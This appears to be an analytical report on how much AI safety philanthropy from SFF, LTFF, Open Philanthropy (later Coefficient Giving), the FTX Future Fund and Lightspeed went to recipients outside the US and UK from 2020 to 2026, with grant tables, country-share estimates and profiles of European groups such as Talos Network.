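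The smaller Swiss programme raises a similar difficulty. LTFF first gave $34,064 for a six-week course for students in Switzerland, then $11,094 for four extra places. According to a comment under *Long-Term Future Fund May 2021 grant recommendations* (2021), the programme ended up taking candidates from elsewhere in Europe, including the United Kingdom. Some of this money may therefore have gone to British students.

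The 12.9% is also uncertain because many grants have no known location. Grants to unnamed people with no stated location account for $225,000. Another $625,000 from the second and third reports is unclassified, partly because two grantees asked LTFF not to report on them. If all of this money went abroad, the share would be 31%.

This section does not calculate the share of the Long-Term Future Fund's (LTFF's) 2020 grants that went outside the US and UK. The fund's *November 2020* (2020) describes a grant of up to $150,000 for Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, to do a doctorate at Cambridge in the UK. The fund was so small then that this grant equalled about a tenth of its 2020 spending.

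### Open Philanthropy and the Georgetown grant

The largest Open Philanthropy award abroad identified for 2020 funded machine learning research in Canada. Good Ventures' *University of Toronto — Machine Learning Research* (2020) lists $520,000 over four years for three students and a postdoctoral researcher to work with Chris Maddison, a former Open Philanthropy doctoral fellow. The 2020 grants examined here total $3.6 million, too little of the year's giving to estimate the percentage that went abroad.

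In 2021 Open Philanthropy funded two researchers at the University of Tübingen to work on robustness, which means keeping an AI system reliable when its inputs are unusual or when someone is trying to fool it. Open Philanthropy recommended two three-year grants, $590,000 for Wieland Brendel's work and $300,000 for Matthias Hein's.

Two grants to Canadian institutions that year supported one project on whether AI systems could be conscious and, if so, whether people would owe them moral consideration. Good Ventures' *Université de Montréal — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) records one, and Open Philanthropy describes the other, to the Montreal institute Mila. Open Philanthropy filed both under risks from advanced AI, although it isn't obvious that the project was meant to reduce severe harm.

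Hypermind, a French forecasting company, had two contracts to predict AI progress. Good Ventures' *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament* (2021) covers the smaller, at $121,124. Open Philanthropy's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting* (2021) lists the larger under the focus area "Forecasting", though its description places it within AI risk, so a reader who filtered the database by focus area would miss it.

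These German, Canadian and French awards totalled $1.61 million in 2021. The American and British AI grants examined for that year totalled $65.98 million, so the share abroad was about 2.4%. A single grant made up more than half of the American and British total. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* (2021) records $38,920,000 over three years for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington that analyses technology and national security.

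Leaving out the CSET grant raises the foreign share from 2.4% to 5.6%, though the amount going abroad stays the same. Counting only the first of the grant's three years towards 2021 gives a share of 3.9%. A full adjustment would also spread out the other long grants, such as the five-year award to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* now lists that award at $11,955,246, after an update in April 2024.

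The size of the CSET grant also depends on the source. CSET reports a $42 million donation. Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists two grants to CSET in August 2021, $38.92 million under AI risk and $3.33 million under biosecurity, which total $42.25 million. Using CSET's figure would therefore count biosecurity money as AI safety money.

Large grants also make the funder's own growth hard to measure. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* fits a straight line to the yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and finds growth of $9.3 million a year, after inflation. With only seven totals, the standard error is $4.9 million. If there were no real trend, a slope at least that steep in either direction would appear about 11% of the time.

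The table compares the funders where there is enough information to calculate a share.

| List | Total | Identified abroad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, second round of 2020 | $3.61 million | $0.02 million | 0.4% |
| SFF, 2021 | $19.37 million | $0.20 million | 1.0% |
| LTFF, 2021 reports | $4.71 million | $0.61 million | 12.9% |
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 AI grants examined | $67.59 million | $1.61 million | 2.4% |
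| The three 2021 lists together | $89.58 million | $2.42 million | 2.7% |

The last row leaves out $2.09 million that SFF recommended for LTFF, to avoid counting it twice. The Open Philanthropy total is incomplete. For example, it omits an earlier CSET grant from January 2021, which would lower the share going abroad. Any missing grants to foreign recipients would raise that share. The SFF and LTFF totals also include money for other causes.

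The 2.7% is therefore a rough starting point for the trend. SFF's figures are more comparable across years. The share of its funding that went to groups operating outside the US and UK rose from 1.0% in 2021 to 9.8% in its main 2025 round. That rise is larger than the uncertainty about groups with no clear base, but it would have been much smaller if the Center on Long-Term Risk had still been in Berlin in 2021.

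### Grants to individuals

LTFF funded all three individuals identified abroad. David Manheim received $80,000 to study how different AI risks relate to one another, then $70,000 to continue work on biological risk and policy while setting up an organisation in Israel. That organisation, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, appears again in SFF's 2025 round. The $70,000 grant may not count as AI safety funding, because its description doesn't mention AI.

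Adam Shimi received $77,355 in two grants for independent alignment research. LTFF's report gives no address, but Shimi had just finished a doctorate at IRIT, a computer science institute in Toulouse, so the best guess is that Shimi lived in France. Fabio Haenel, who had a degree from Wrocław in Poland, received $1,571 for a summer school in Barcelona. Haenel seems likely to have lived in continental Europe, though not necessarily in Poland or Spain.

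Other grant descriptions give even less information about where the recipient lived. One grantee, who was to build a tool for examining neural networks, used the pseudonym Gurkenglas, which is German for "pickle jar". The name is weak evidence that the grantee spoke German and weaker evidence that they lived in Germany, so the $14,125 is not assigned to any country. Another unnamed grantee was a doctoral student at Oxford, so that grant counts as British.

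Recipients may also use their grants in a different country from the one their background suggests. Amon Elders had helped found a student society in Amsterdam and had worked in Genoa, but LTFF's $250,000 grant was for a doctorate in Britain, where Elders had few other sources of funding as a non-UK citizen. Kristaps Zilgalvis was living in Belgium when LTFF gave $250,000 for a biology degree in San Diego. Both grants were among the largest in the 2021 reports.

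Open Philanthropy's grants to individuals are harder to assign to countries because it pools them. Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) records about $2.3 million for ten doctoral students in a single entry, without listing countries. If the awards were equal and one went to a student abroad, the foreign total would rise by about $230,000, more than SFF gave abroad in either year.

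The 2021 class had four students and about $1 million in funding, which Open Philanthropy called an estimate partly because exchange rates might change. The mention of exchange rates could mean that one of the four was studying outside the United States, or it could be standard wording. Longterm Wiki's entry *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers — Scholarship Support* covers scholarships for several people. Its description mentions a $700 refund in September 2020 but doesn't break the money down by country.

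### Regions with no identified recipients

None of the AI safety recipients identified for these two years was in Africa or Latin America, and the only one in Asia was Manheim in Israel. The closest to a grant in China was $4,950 for Kai Sandbrink, a doctoral student at Oxford who hoped to spend part of the degree at Peking University. The organisations funded in continental Europe were in Germany, Switzerland, France, Sweden and probably Czechia. LTFF also gave $27,000 to a professor in New Zealand, but for research on which islands could survive a catastrophe that blocked sunlight, not for AI safety.

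These gaps probably aren't due to difficulty in paying foreign institutions. In July and August 2021, Good Ventures' database records $2.43 million for malaria vaccine trials at five institutes in Kenya, Tanzania, Mali and Burkina Faso. It also records a $4 million grant to Dezernat Zukunft, a German think tank on economic policy. That grant was larger than the three funders' total identified AI safety funding abroad for both years.

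The grantmakers' own reasoning explains this better, at least for LTFF. Adam Gleave, one of its managers, wrote in the May 2021 report that about twenty leading universities produce most of the top academic work on AI, and he expected doctoral applicants elsewhere to be much weaker. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, defended the San Diego grant partly by arguing that a good American or British university brings a student closer to others working on the long-term future. Managers who held these views had a reason to pay for a promising applicant in Belgium or the Netherlands to move, and less reason to support a new group there.

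## 2022 to 2024: a new funder, its collapse and the first national organisations

Between January 2022 and March 2024, SFF, LTFF and a new funder, the FTX Future Fund, awarded about $7.1 million to recipients identified outside the United States and the United Kingdom (own calculation). About 70% of this was for continental Europe and 20% for Israel. The FTX Future Fund collapsed within a year and may not have paid everything it had promised.

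| Region | Future Fund, 2022 | SFF, 2022 and 2023 | LTFF, January 2022 to March 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental Europe | $1,335,000 | $3,170,000 | $501,000 | $5,006,000 |
| Israel | $520,000 | $740,000 | $140,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Australia | $275,000 | $83,000 | $90,000 | $448,000 |
| Canada | none found | none found | $154,000 | $154,000 |
| Asia outside Israel | none found | none found | $94,000 | $94,000 |
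| Africa | none found | none found | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Latin America | none found | none found | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Total | $2,130,000 | $3,993,000 | $997,000 | $7,120,000 |

The table has no figures for Open Philanthropy's AI and capacity-building grants, so the true total is higher, perhaps much higher. In 2021 Open Philanthropy supplied two thirds of the money identified as going abroad. For 2022 to 2024, its only grants with both a year and a country identified in this report are the two for Florian Tramèr's work in Zürich, which total $155,000. The shares below therefore describe the smaller funders, and the shares for the whole field could be quite different.

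### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund in February 2022, mainly with money from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) reports that the fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million by the end of June, including 76 worth $20 million under artificial intelligence. Longterm Wiki gives a higher figure for AI safety over the same four months, about $32 million.

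The fund found its recipients in three ways. Its staff chose some themselves. An open call drew more than 1,700 applications in three weeks, and the fund accepted 69 of them. It also gave more than 100 regrantors budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars each, and usually approved their choices within 72 hours.

The fund's public lists, as they stood in July 2022, include these recipients abroad:

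| Recipient | Amount | Country | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | $820,000 | Switzerland | Staff or open call |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | $320,000 | Israel | Staff or open call |
| ALTER, for a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy | $200,000 | Israel | Regrantor |
| Olle Häggström, Chalmers University of Technology | $380,000 | Sweden | Regrantor |
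| AI Safety Support | $200,000 | Australia, probably | Staff or open call |
| EffiSciences | $135,000 | France | Staff or open call |
| Good Ancestors Project | $75,000 | Australia | Regrantor |

The descriptions of the Simon Institute and Good Ancestors grants mention long-term or existential risks but not AI. Without those two, the sum is $1,235,000. That is 9.6% of the $12.9 million in AI safety grants identifiable in the lists, or 6.2% of the $20 million the fund reported for AI. Three more grants, totalling $353,000, may have gone to people in Denmark, Czechia and Ireland. Counting them would raise the 9.6% share to 12.3%.

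Regrantors sent $580,000 to AI safety work outside the United States and the United Kingdom, slightly less than the $655,000 sent through the other two channels. One might have expected them to send more, since Beckstead and colleagues thought that regrantors were, as hoped, using local knowledge to find projects the staff would have missed. The $580,000 was 7.7% of the money in the listed AI regrants, but that total includes a $5 million regrant to Ought, an American developer of AI research tools. Of the money in the other, smaller regrants, 23% went abroad.

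None of the AI safety recipients identified was in Africa, Latin America or any part of Asia other than Israel. The fund was able to finance organisations in some of these places, since it invested $3.6 million in a vaccine company with a Singaporean legal form and gave $200,000 to a children's foundation in India.

### What happened to the recipients

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022. The Future Fund's whole team resigned, saying they believed the fund could not honour its committed grants. Longterm Wiki puts the undelivered commitments at about $160 million, but this is probably too high. The fund had already made $132 million in grants by June and expected to make another $25 million soon. Together these come to $157 million, so the $160 million figure appears to be the total the fund had ever promised, including money it had already paid.

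The fund's website soon stopped showing its grants. In December, Smith pointed readers to copies in the Internet Archive but suspected that the lists were incomplete (*How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, 2022). The fund's own update supports this suspicion, since it lists 262 grants worth $132 million, while the 112 entries used above total $91.3 million. Many of the missing grants were probably small ones to individuals, because 119 of the 262 were below $50,000.

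The surviving lists don't show which grants the fund had paid by November, so the loss to each foreign recipient is unknown. Later grants from SFF and LTFF give some idea of who found other money:

- ALTER had $340,000 recommended in SFF's second round of 2023.
- AI Safety Support received $50,000 from LTFF in June 2023 for one researcher's stipend and expenses.
- EffiSciences was recommended only $10,000 in 2023.
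- The Simon Institute and Good Ancestors do not appear again in either funder's public lists until SFF's 2024 round.

These grants come to $400,000 for 2023, less than a quarter of the $1,750,000 that the Future Fund had promised the same groups. The groups may not have lost the rest, since some may have received their whole Future Fund grant before the collapse and others may have found money from Open Philanthropy or from donors who don't publish their grants.

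### LTFF: many grants, few addresses

LTFF recommended $13.0 million in grants from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023*). The grants that Zhang and colleagues list for the following eleven months, plus those they withheld from the list, total about $5.0 million (own sum). The table shows the AI safety money that can be placed abroad, either because the entry states a location or because the recipient's base is known.

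| Country | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Czechia | $110,000 | $103,822 |
| Canada | $104,000 | $50,000 |
| Israel | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Switzerland | $134,532 | none found |
| Australia | none found | $90,000 |
| European Union, no single country | $68,750 | none found |
| Philippines | none found | $61,460 |
| Hong Kong | none found | $33,000 |
| France | $24,800 | none found |
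| Sweden | $24,600 | none found |
| Netherlands | none found | $24,484 |
| South Africa | none found | $12,000 |
| Germany | none found | $9,890 |
| Argentina | $6,000 | none found |
| Total | $572,682 | $424,656 |
| Share of all LTFF money | 4.4% | 8.5% |

Most grants have no known location. About 220 of some 260 entries in the first report's table and about 90 of the 117 in the second report's include no place or locatable institution. A typical entry gives a name and a purpose, such as six months of interpretability research. The shares in the table are therefore closer to minimums than to estimates.

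This also explains part of the apparent fall from 12.9% in 2021. The reports for that year described grantees at more length, which made it possible to tell which country people like Adam Shimi were in. Another part comes from PIBBSS, the fellowship that accounted for half of the 2021 figure. LTFF gave it another $280,200 in 2022 and early 2023, but in Nora Ammann's name, with no receiving charity. Counting that money as foreign would raise the first period's share to 6.6%. The $103,822 for PIBBSS in March 2024 counts as Czech because the payee was Epistea.

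LTFF's spending abroad understates how many people it supported there, because it bases stipends on local pay. Bergal and colleagues say that LTFF commonly starts from about 70% of what the grantee could earn in industry where they plan to work. Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of full-time study and research and for starting a group in Buenos Aires. In Manila, $61,460 covered nine months of a training programme with the equivalent of 1.9 full-time staff. Over the same years, LTFF approved one-year stipends of $200,000 for John Wentworth and $220,000 for Alexander Turner, both established alignment researchers.

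The managers' attitude to distant countries had also shifted somewhat since 2021. Caleb Parikh, who assessed the workshop that the London company Conjecture held with Japanese researchers, knew of very little AI safety outreach to strong academic communities in Japan, Singapore or South Korea, and wanted more of it. But Parikh was unfamiliar with the Japanese AI scene, and so found the Japanese guests harder to judge than the American and British ones. A manager in that position can support a foreign project through a group they already trust, as Parikh did, but the money then goes to that group, which in this case was in London.

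Some promising people still moved to the established centres. In April 2024 LTFF gave Sienka Dounia $8,500 to relocate from Chad to London for a research project. The grant is the only entry in the two reports that mentions Chad, and it counts as British funding.

#### The shortage of 2023

LTFF's funding became unreliable after the collapse. The fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, when less money was available for long-term causes generally. At the new standard, it would have turned down 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Applications kept rising, from 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

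By 3 July 2023 LTFF had $992,871 in reserve, about one month's spending at its recent rate. Its managers put on hold roughly the lowest-rated 40% of the grants that had already passed the higher standard, though they expected to make several of them after raising more money. The standard rose again, peaked around September, and returned to its early 2023 level by spring 2024.

Total grants fell from about $810,000 a month in the first period to $450,000 in the second, while the amount identified as going abroad hardly changed, from $36,000 a month to $39,000. The shortage may still have hurt foreign applicants. The second figure for money abroad depends on the single PIBBSS grant, and LTFF did not publish where the applicants on hold lived. A delay of several months could easily have led a newcomer with no local funder to take another job.

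### SFF: a jump in 2022

SFF made large grants to several foreign organisations in these years, while LTFF mostly supported individuals and small projects. The table counts grants by the recipient's operating base and leaves out those that clearly work on other causes.

| Round | Total | Recipients identified abroad | Amount abroad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2022 | $8.59 million | 4 | $1,250,000 | 14.6% |
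| Second half of 2022 | $9.55 million | 1 | $214,000 | 2.2% |
| First half of 2023 | $20.54 million | 3 | $1,054,000 | 5.1% |
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed | $18.78 million | 9 | $1,475,000 | 7.9% |

Over whole years, the share rose from 1.0% in 2021 to 8.1% in 2022, then fell to 6.4% in 2023. It was 9.8% in the main round of 2025, so most of the rise between 2021 and 2025 had happened by 2022.

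In the first half of 2022, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $425,000 for the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague, $400,000 for ALTER, $381,000 for the Simon Institute and $44,000 for the Existential Risk Observatory in the Netherlands. The payee for the Simon Institute's grant was an American charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism USA, so it would count as a US grant under the legal-recipient rule.

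The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H2 S-Process Recommendations* (2022) lists only one recipient clearly outside the United States and the United Kingdom, SaferAI in France ($214,000). The Future Society ($84,000) is a doubtful case because it has staff on both sides of the Atlantic. The share going outside the two countries fell from 14.6% to 2.2% in six months, but a single round shows little. If the grants to ALTER and the Prague group had come six months later, the share would have risen from 5.5% to 10.0%.

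The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists three recipients outside the United States and the United Kingdom: PIBBSS ($460,000), the Norwegian Centre for Long-Term Policy ($325,000) and Holtman Systems Research ($269,000), which is probably Dutch. Holtman's grant was to be paid to AI Safety Support Ltd, so the legal-recipient rule would probably count Dutch work as Australian. The same round recommended $3,247,000, about three times the total for these three recipients, for one American team at the Alignment Research Center that tested AI models for dangerous abilities.

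#### Lightspeed's part in the 2023 total

The second round of 2023 combined two processes with separate groups of recommenders. The recommenders for Lightspeed Grants, the programme funded mainly by Tallinn, recommended $1,194,000 for the groups identified abroad, or 12.4% of their $9.62 million. SFF's own recommenders recommended $281,000 for those groups, or 3.1% of their $9.16 million.

Lightspeed's recommenders may have been keener on foreign groups, but the order of decisions also matters. Lightspeed set its amounts first, and SFF took them into account to avoid giving applicants too much (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023), so a group that Lightspeed had already funded well would get little from SFF. The Prague research group, for example, received $231,500 from Lightspeed and $12,000 from SFF. The combined share of 7.9% is therefore a better measure of support for foreign groups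 than either share alone.

The foreign share also depends on which causes are counted. The round included $836,000 for SecureDNA, whose payee was then a Swiss foundation, and $378,000 for Fønix, a shelter project paid through a Swedish charity. Neither works on AI safety, but counting grants regardless of purpose would add both and nearly double the foreign share, to 14.3%. Two grants are harder to classify: $178,000 for AI Forensics, which audits the algorithms of online platforms, and $126,600 for a rationality research project at Effective Altruism Sweden. Adding only those two would raise the share to 9.5%.

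The largest doubt about location concerns PIBBSS, which had no fixed base. SFF's grants to it count as Czech only because Epistea received them. Without PIBBSS, the share for the two years together falls from 6.9% to 5.8%.

A copy of SFF's home page kept by Longterm Wiki gives yearly totals of $16 million for 2022 and $33 million for 2023, while the lists add up to $18.1 million and $39.3 million. The home page's 2023 total is probably lower because it leaves out most or all of Lightspeed's money. Some recommended grants may also have fallen through, which could explain the 2022 difference.

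### The first grants to national and regional groups

Before 2022, the only identified recipients outside the United States and the United Kingdom that resembled national AI safety groups were a Swiss student programme and AI Safety Support in Australia. Over the next two years, groups in more than a dozen places received publicly disclosed grants. The dates below are for the earliest grant found to each group. A group may have existed or had private support before then.

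| Place | Group or project | First grant found | Amount | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czechia | Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | First half of 2022 | $425,000 | SFF |
| Israel | ALTER | First half of 2022 | $400,000 | SFF |
| Switzerland | Simon Institute | First half of 2022 | $381,000 | SFF |
| Netherlands | Existential Risk Observatory | First half of 2022 | $44,000 | SFF |
| Canada | Wyatt Tessari's network for AI safety | May 2022 | $87,000 | LTFF |
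| France | EffiSciences | By July 2022 | $135,000 | Future Fund |
| Australia | Good Ancestors Project | By July 2022 | $75,000 | Future Fund |
| Sweden | Groups covering three universities | October 2022 | $10,000 | LTFF |
| Norway | Centre for Long-Term Policy | First half of 2023 | $325,000 | SFF |
| Argentina | Iván Godoy's group in Buenos Aires | April 2023 | $6,000 | LTFF |
| South Africa | Benjamin Sturgeon's research and local organising | June 2023 | $12,000 | LTFF |
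| Germany | AI Safety Aachen | Second half of 2023 | $3,000 | Lightspeed |
| Several European countries | ENAIS, a network of AI safety groups | Second half of 2023 | $55,000 | Lightspeed |
| Philippines | WhiteBox Research | December 2023 | $61,460 | LTFF |
| Hong Kong | Teaching and a workshop at the University of Hong Kong | January 2024 | $33,000 | LTFF |

ALTER and the Simon Institute also had Future Fund grants in the first half of 2022, and the records don't show which funder gave first. In France, SaferAI followed EffiSciences within months. The German date applies only to groups meant to build the field locally, because Open Philanthropy had already funded researchers in Tübingen in 2021.

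The lists examined contain no grant to an AI safety group in Kenya before SFF's 2025 recommendation for the ILINA Program. In the Spanish-speaking countries, the earliest dated grant to a local group is Godoy's $6,000, but Open Philanthropy's grant to the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales could be older. The missing Open Philanthropy figures could also change other dates, especially for groups that received a large grant from that funder before applying elsewhere.

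The order in the table roughly fits the way the field recruits people. Groups in Europe and Israel got funding first, often several hundred thousand dollars. Groups in Africa, Latin America and East Asia got it later, through small LTFF grants to a person or a pilot project. None of the later groups received a grant from the Future Fund or SFF in these years.

### More recipients or larger grants

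SFF's lists are the best test of where the growth came from, because they name nearly every recipient and cover whole years.

| Year | Recipients identified abroad | Amount abroad | Average per recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 2022 | 5 | $1,464,000 | $293,000 |
| 2023, with Lightspeed | 11 | $2,529,000 | $230,000 |

Between 2021 and 2023 the number of recipients rose elevenfold, while the average amount each received rose by 15%. From 2022 to 2023 the average fell, partly because Lightspeed made some very small grants, and the total grew only because there were more recipients. A similar comparison isn't possible for LTFF because the countries of so many of its grantees are unknown.

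A few organisations still received most of the money. Epistea was the payee for 39% of the money SFF recommended abroad in 2022 and 2023, and for almost half of the money it recommended in continental Europe. This money was for the Prague research group, PIBBSS and Epistea's own work. Epistea, ALTER and SaferAI together accounted for 71% of the total abroad.

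## 2025 and 2026: continental Europe

Public records show between $1.6 million and $7.0 million of AI safety philanthropy for continental Europe in 2025 (own calculation). The range is wide mainly because the dates of several Coefficient Giving grants are uncertain. Coefficient and SFF supplied almost all of this money. At the top of the range, about 70% was for policy work or training people to do it. The largest recipient, Talos Network, runs a fellowship that places people in and around European Union institutions.

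### Coefficient Giving's grants

The table lists the Coefficient grants identified for the region that may date from 2025 or 2026.

| Recipient | Country | Amount | Length | Purpose | Award date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talos Network, as "Training for Good" (two grants) | Belgium or Germany | $461,069 | Two rounds of a seven-month programme | Fellowship in EU technology policy, operating costs | January 2025 |
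| ML4Good | Not established | $140,382 | Not established | AI safety bootcamps | Probably early 2025 |
| Talos Network (two grants) | Belgium or Germany | $1,493,840 | Not established | General support | After July 2024 |
| AI Safety Hungary | Hungary | $22,450 | Not established | Seminars and career guidance | Late 2024 or early 2025 |
| ELLIS Institute Tübingen | Germany | $1,000,000 | Not established | AI safety research | Announced January 2026 |
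| Simon Institute for Longterm Governance | Switzerland | $1,461,194 | Two years | General support | Not established |

Only the first entry is certainly from 2025. Good Ventures' *Training for Good* (2025) records it under Talos Network's former name, so a search for "Talos" would miss it. The larger Talos entry at Good Ventures followed support in July 2024. It still lists the funder as Open Philanthropy, so the grants probably predate the funder's name change in November 2025.

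It is unclear whether the ML4Good grant counts as continental European. Open Philanthropy set it in pounds (£114,504), so the recipient may be British, and the bootcamps could take place in several countries. The Hungarian grant is easy to overlook because Open Philanthropy filed it under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", although it came from a call for work on risks from transformative AI.

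The total for 2025 is therefore between $461,069 and $4.58 million, depending on which grants in the table belong to that year. If Coefficient made the ELLIS award in January 2026, the 2025 maximum falls to $3.58 million and $1 million moves to 2026. No other Coefficient grant to the region has been identified for 2026.

Several other grants were made, or probably made, in 2024. The $130,000 for ETH Zürich's benchmark of AI agents dates from that September. Open Philanthropy also gave €786,060 (about $828,979) over two years to the Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany, where Kevin Jablonka's team was to test whether AI agents can solve problems about the structure of organic molecules. That grant was online by 18 December 2024. Open Philanthropy gave Talos $662,378 in July, which brings the total for the three grants to $1.62 million. In the previous section, only $155,000 of Coefficient's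 money for the region could be dated to 2022 to 2024. The Jena and Talos grants raise that figure to about $1.65 million.

Open Philanthropy listed 25 AI grants from around December 2024 to March 2025, and the 24 with a published amount total $27.9 million. Talos received $461,069, or 1.7% of that, and adding ML4Good raises the region's share to 2.2%. In 2021, the funder's share for all countries abroad was 2.4%, so Europe's position does not seem to have improved much. This estimate is rough because a few months of grants are a small sample. If the larger Talos grant had fallen in the same period, the region's share would have been 7.1%.

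### Talos Network and its American funder

Talos trains people for careers in AI policy and pays for some of their first jobs. About 50 people a year join an eight-week reading group with guest speakers, followed by a week in Brussels meeting officials and researchers. The strongest fellows then spend six months in a paid placement at a think tank, government body or international organisation. A placement costs Talos about €20,000. Talos also planned to start a programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years of work experience, because they can move directly into senior posts.

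Talos Network reported that applications to its fellowship rose from 32 in 2022 to 1,000 for spring 2025. Its money was due to run out in January 2025, and it was looking for $2.9 million to cover the year. The two Coefficient entries that may belong to 2025 add up to $1.95 million, about two thirds of the target. Conrad's Manifund page, *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, shows that the appeal there raised nothing.

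Coefficient has supplied most of Talos Network's budget, which Talos regards as a problem because some government bodies and think tanks can't accept, or are reluctant to accept, a fellow whose salary comes entirely from one American donor. For 2026, Talos projected a budget of €2.5 million and expected about 80% of it from previous donors. It sought the other €500,000 from new sources, beginning with €200,000 for placements in European government institutions. Talos was not certain that the source of funding mattered much, but its early evidence suggested that a wider mix of donors makes sensitive placements easier.

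According to Talos, 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. That is a high rate, but people who apply for such a fellowship already want this kind of career, and some would have found a way in without it. A commenter on the appeal asked whether Talos fellows reduce AI risk more than the people who would otherwise have been hired, which the placement rate doesn't measure.

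The fellowship also makes it harder to tell where the money is spent. SaferAI, the Simon Institute and the Swiss group Pour Demain have hosted fellows, so Coefficient's money can pay for work at organisations that have no direct Coefficient grant. Another host, the Ada Lovelace Institute, is in London. If a quarter of the $1.95 million paid for placements and other work in Britain, continental Europe's total would fall by about $490,000.

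### The other main organisations

SFF has funded all eight of the organisations below. The amounts are its main-round recommendations, including matching pledges.

| Organisation | Country | SFF, 2024 | SFF, 2025 | Other support identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group | Czechia | $64,000 | $706,000 | Lightspeed, 2023 |
| Simon Institute | Switzerland | $364,000 | $400,000 | Coefficient; a Future Fund promise in 2022 |
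| SaferAI | France | $95,000 | $311,000 | $100,000 through Manifund |
| Legal Safety Lab | Netherlands | $29,000 | $101,000 | None found |
| Langsikt | Norway | $199,000 | None | Coefficient, for aid policy |
| Talos Network | Belgium or Germany | $123,000 | None | Coefficient |
| Pour Demain | Switzerland | $70,000 | None | None found |
| CeSIA | France | $48,000 | None | $150,000 from unnamed sources |

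SFF recommended $992,000 for these groups in 2024 and $1,518,000 in 2025, 53% more, but only four of the eight were on the 2025 list. The other four may not have applied, or may have had enough money from elsewhere, as Talos perhaps did.

#### Policy groups

The Simon Institute, in Geneva, works on how governments can cooperate through international bodies to reduce catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's (now Coefficient's) two-year grant of $1,461,194 is more than SFF's three main-round recommendations for the institute since 2022 combined ($1,145,000). The grant averages about $731,000 a year, so Coefficient probably gave the institute more than SFF did over those two years.

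SaferAI does technical and governance research and runs education programmes, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support for SaferAI*. That entry lists the $100,000 through Manifund, but the year is not established. Of SFF's $311,000 in 2025, $111,000 was a one-to-one matching pledge with a year-end deadline.

CeSIA, also in France, brings together AI experts with different views at round tables and panels. On Manifund, it reported that it had already raised $150,000 for this work. A would-be donor complained there that the project had a high minimum, a short deadline and little publicity, and asked how else to give. Florent Berthet replied that donors could give to EffiSciences, which was CeSIA's legal home until CeSIA registered separately. A donor's records could list such a gift under EffiSciences without mentioning CeSIA.

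Langsikt works between research and policy in Norway. Open Philanthropy gave it $484,000 over two years for work on Norwegian foreign aid, which doesn't count as AI safety funding here. That amount is more than twice Langsikt's SFF recommendation for 2024.

Much less is on record about the two smallest policy groups, Pour Demain and Legal Safety Lab. Pour Demain's only identified grant is the $70,000 from SFF in 2024. Legal Safety Lab appears to work on the law around AI, judging by its name and the legal charity that received its 2024 money. The $101,000 it was granted in 2025 had no matching condition.

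#### Research groups

The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group in Prague studies how people and AI systems interact. SFF's recommendations for it fell from $425,000 in 2022 to $64,000 in 2024, then rose to $706,000 in 2025. Swings this large make it hard for the group to offer researchers multi-year contracts unless it has other income or savings.

The Tübingen grant supports a new AI safety and alignment group led by Maksym Andriushchenko, who joined the ELLIS Institute in September 2025. ELLIS Institute's *PI Maksym Andriushchenko awarded funding from Coefficient Giving* (2026) gives the amount as $1,000,000. If the grant covers three years, as Coefficient's 2021 grants to the University of Tübingen did, it adds about $333,000 a year to funding for German research.

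#### FABRIC and the end of a large grant

FABRIC, the Czech organiser of educational camps for teenagers, lost its main known funder around this time. Open Philanthropy gave it a $582,000 "exit grant", meant to cover about one year of operations while it looked for money elsewhere. The grant appears in the list next to the Jena award, so it probably dates from late 2024, and FABRIC would have spent much of it in 2025.

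SFF's $85,000 in 2025 would have replaced only 15% of that sum, and $75,000 of the SFF money depended on FABRIC raising an equal amount by June 2026. FABRIC brought Europe at most $85,000 in 2025 if grants are counted when awarded, but the figure could be several times higher if they are counted when spent. The totals here exclude the $212,510 that Open Philanthropy gave the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales over two years, because that grant too probably dates from 2024 and its country is uncertain.

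### Which SFF evaluators backed European groups

SFF's 2025 table shows how much each of the three tracks of evaluators recommended for every applicant. It also has a column for a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that the Survival and Flourishing Fund created by averaging the views of all the real ones. The nine groups in continental Europe, including the probably Dutch AI Standards Lab with Holtman Systems Research, received these amounts (own calculation):

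| Source of recommendation | Whole round | Continental Europe | Share to the region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $14.97 million | $869,000 | 5.8% |
| Freedom Track | $13.99 million | $1,337,000 | 9.6% |
| Fairness Track | $1.80 million | $135,000 | 7.5% |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $3.58 million | $0 | 0% |

The simulated average evaluator recommended no money for any of the nine groups. Six of them got at least 97% of their money from a single track. SaferAI, for example, got $307,000 from the Freedom Track and nothing from the Main Track, while the Simon Institute got all of its $400,000 from the Main Track. European groups seem to have depended on a few evaluators who strongly favored them.

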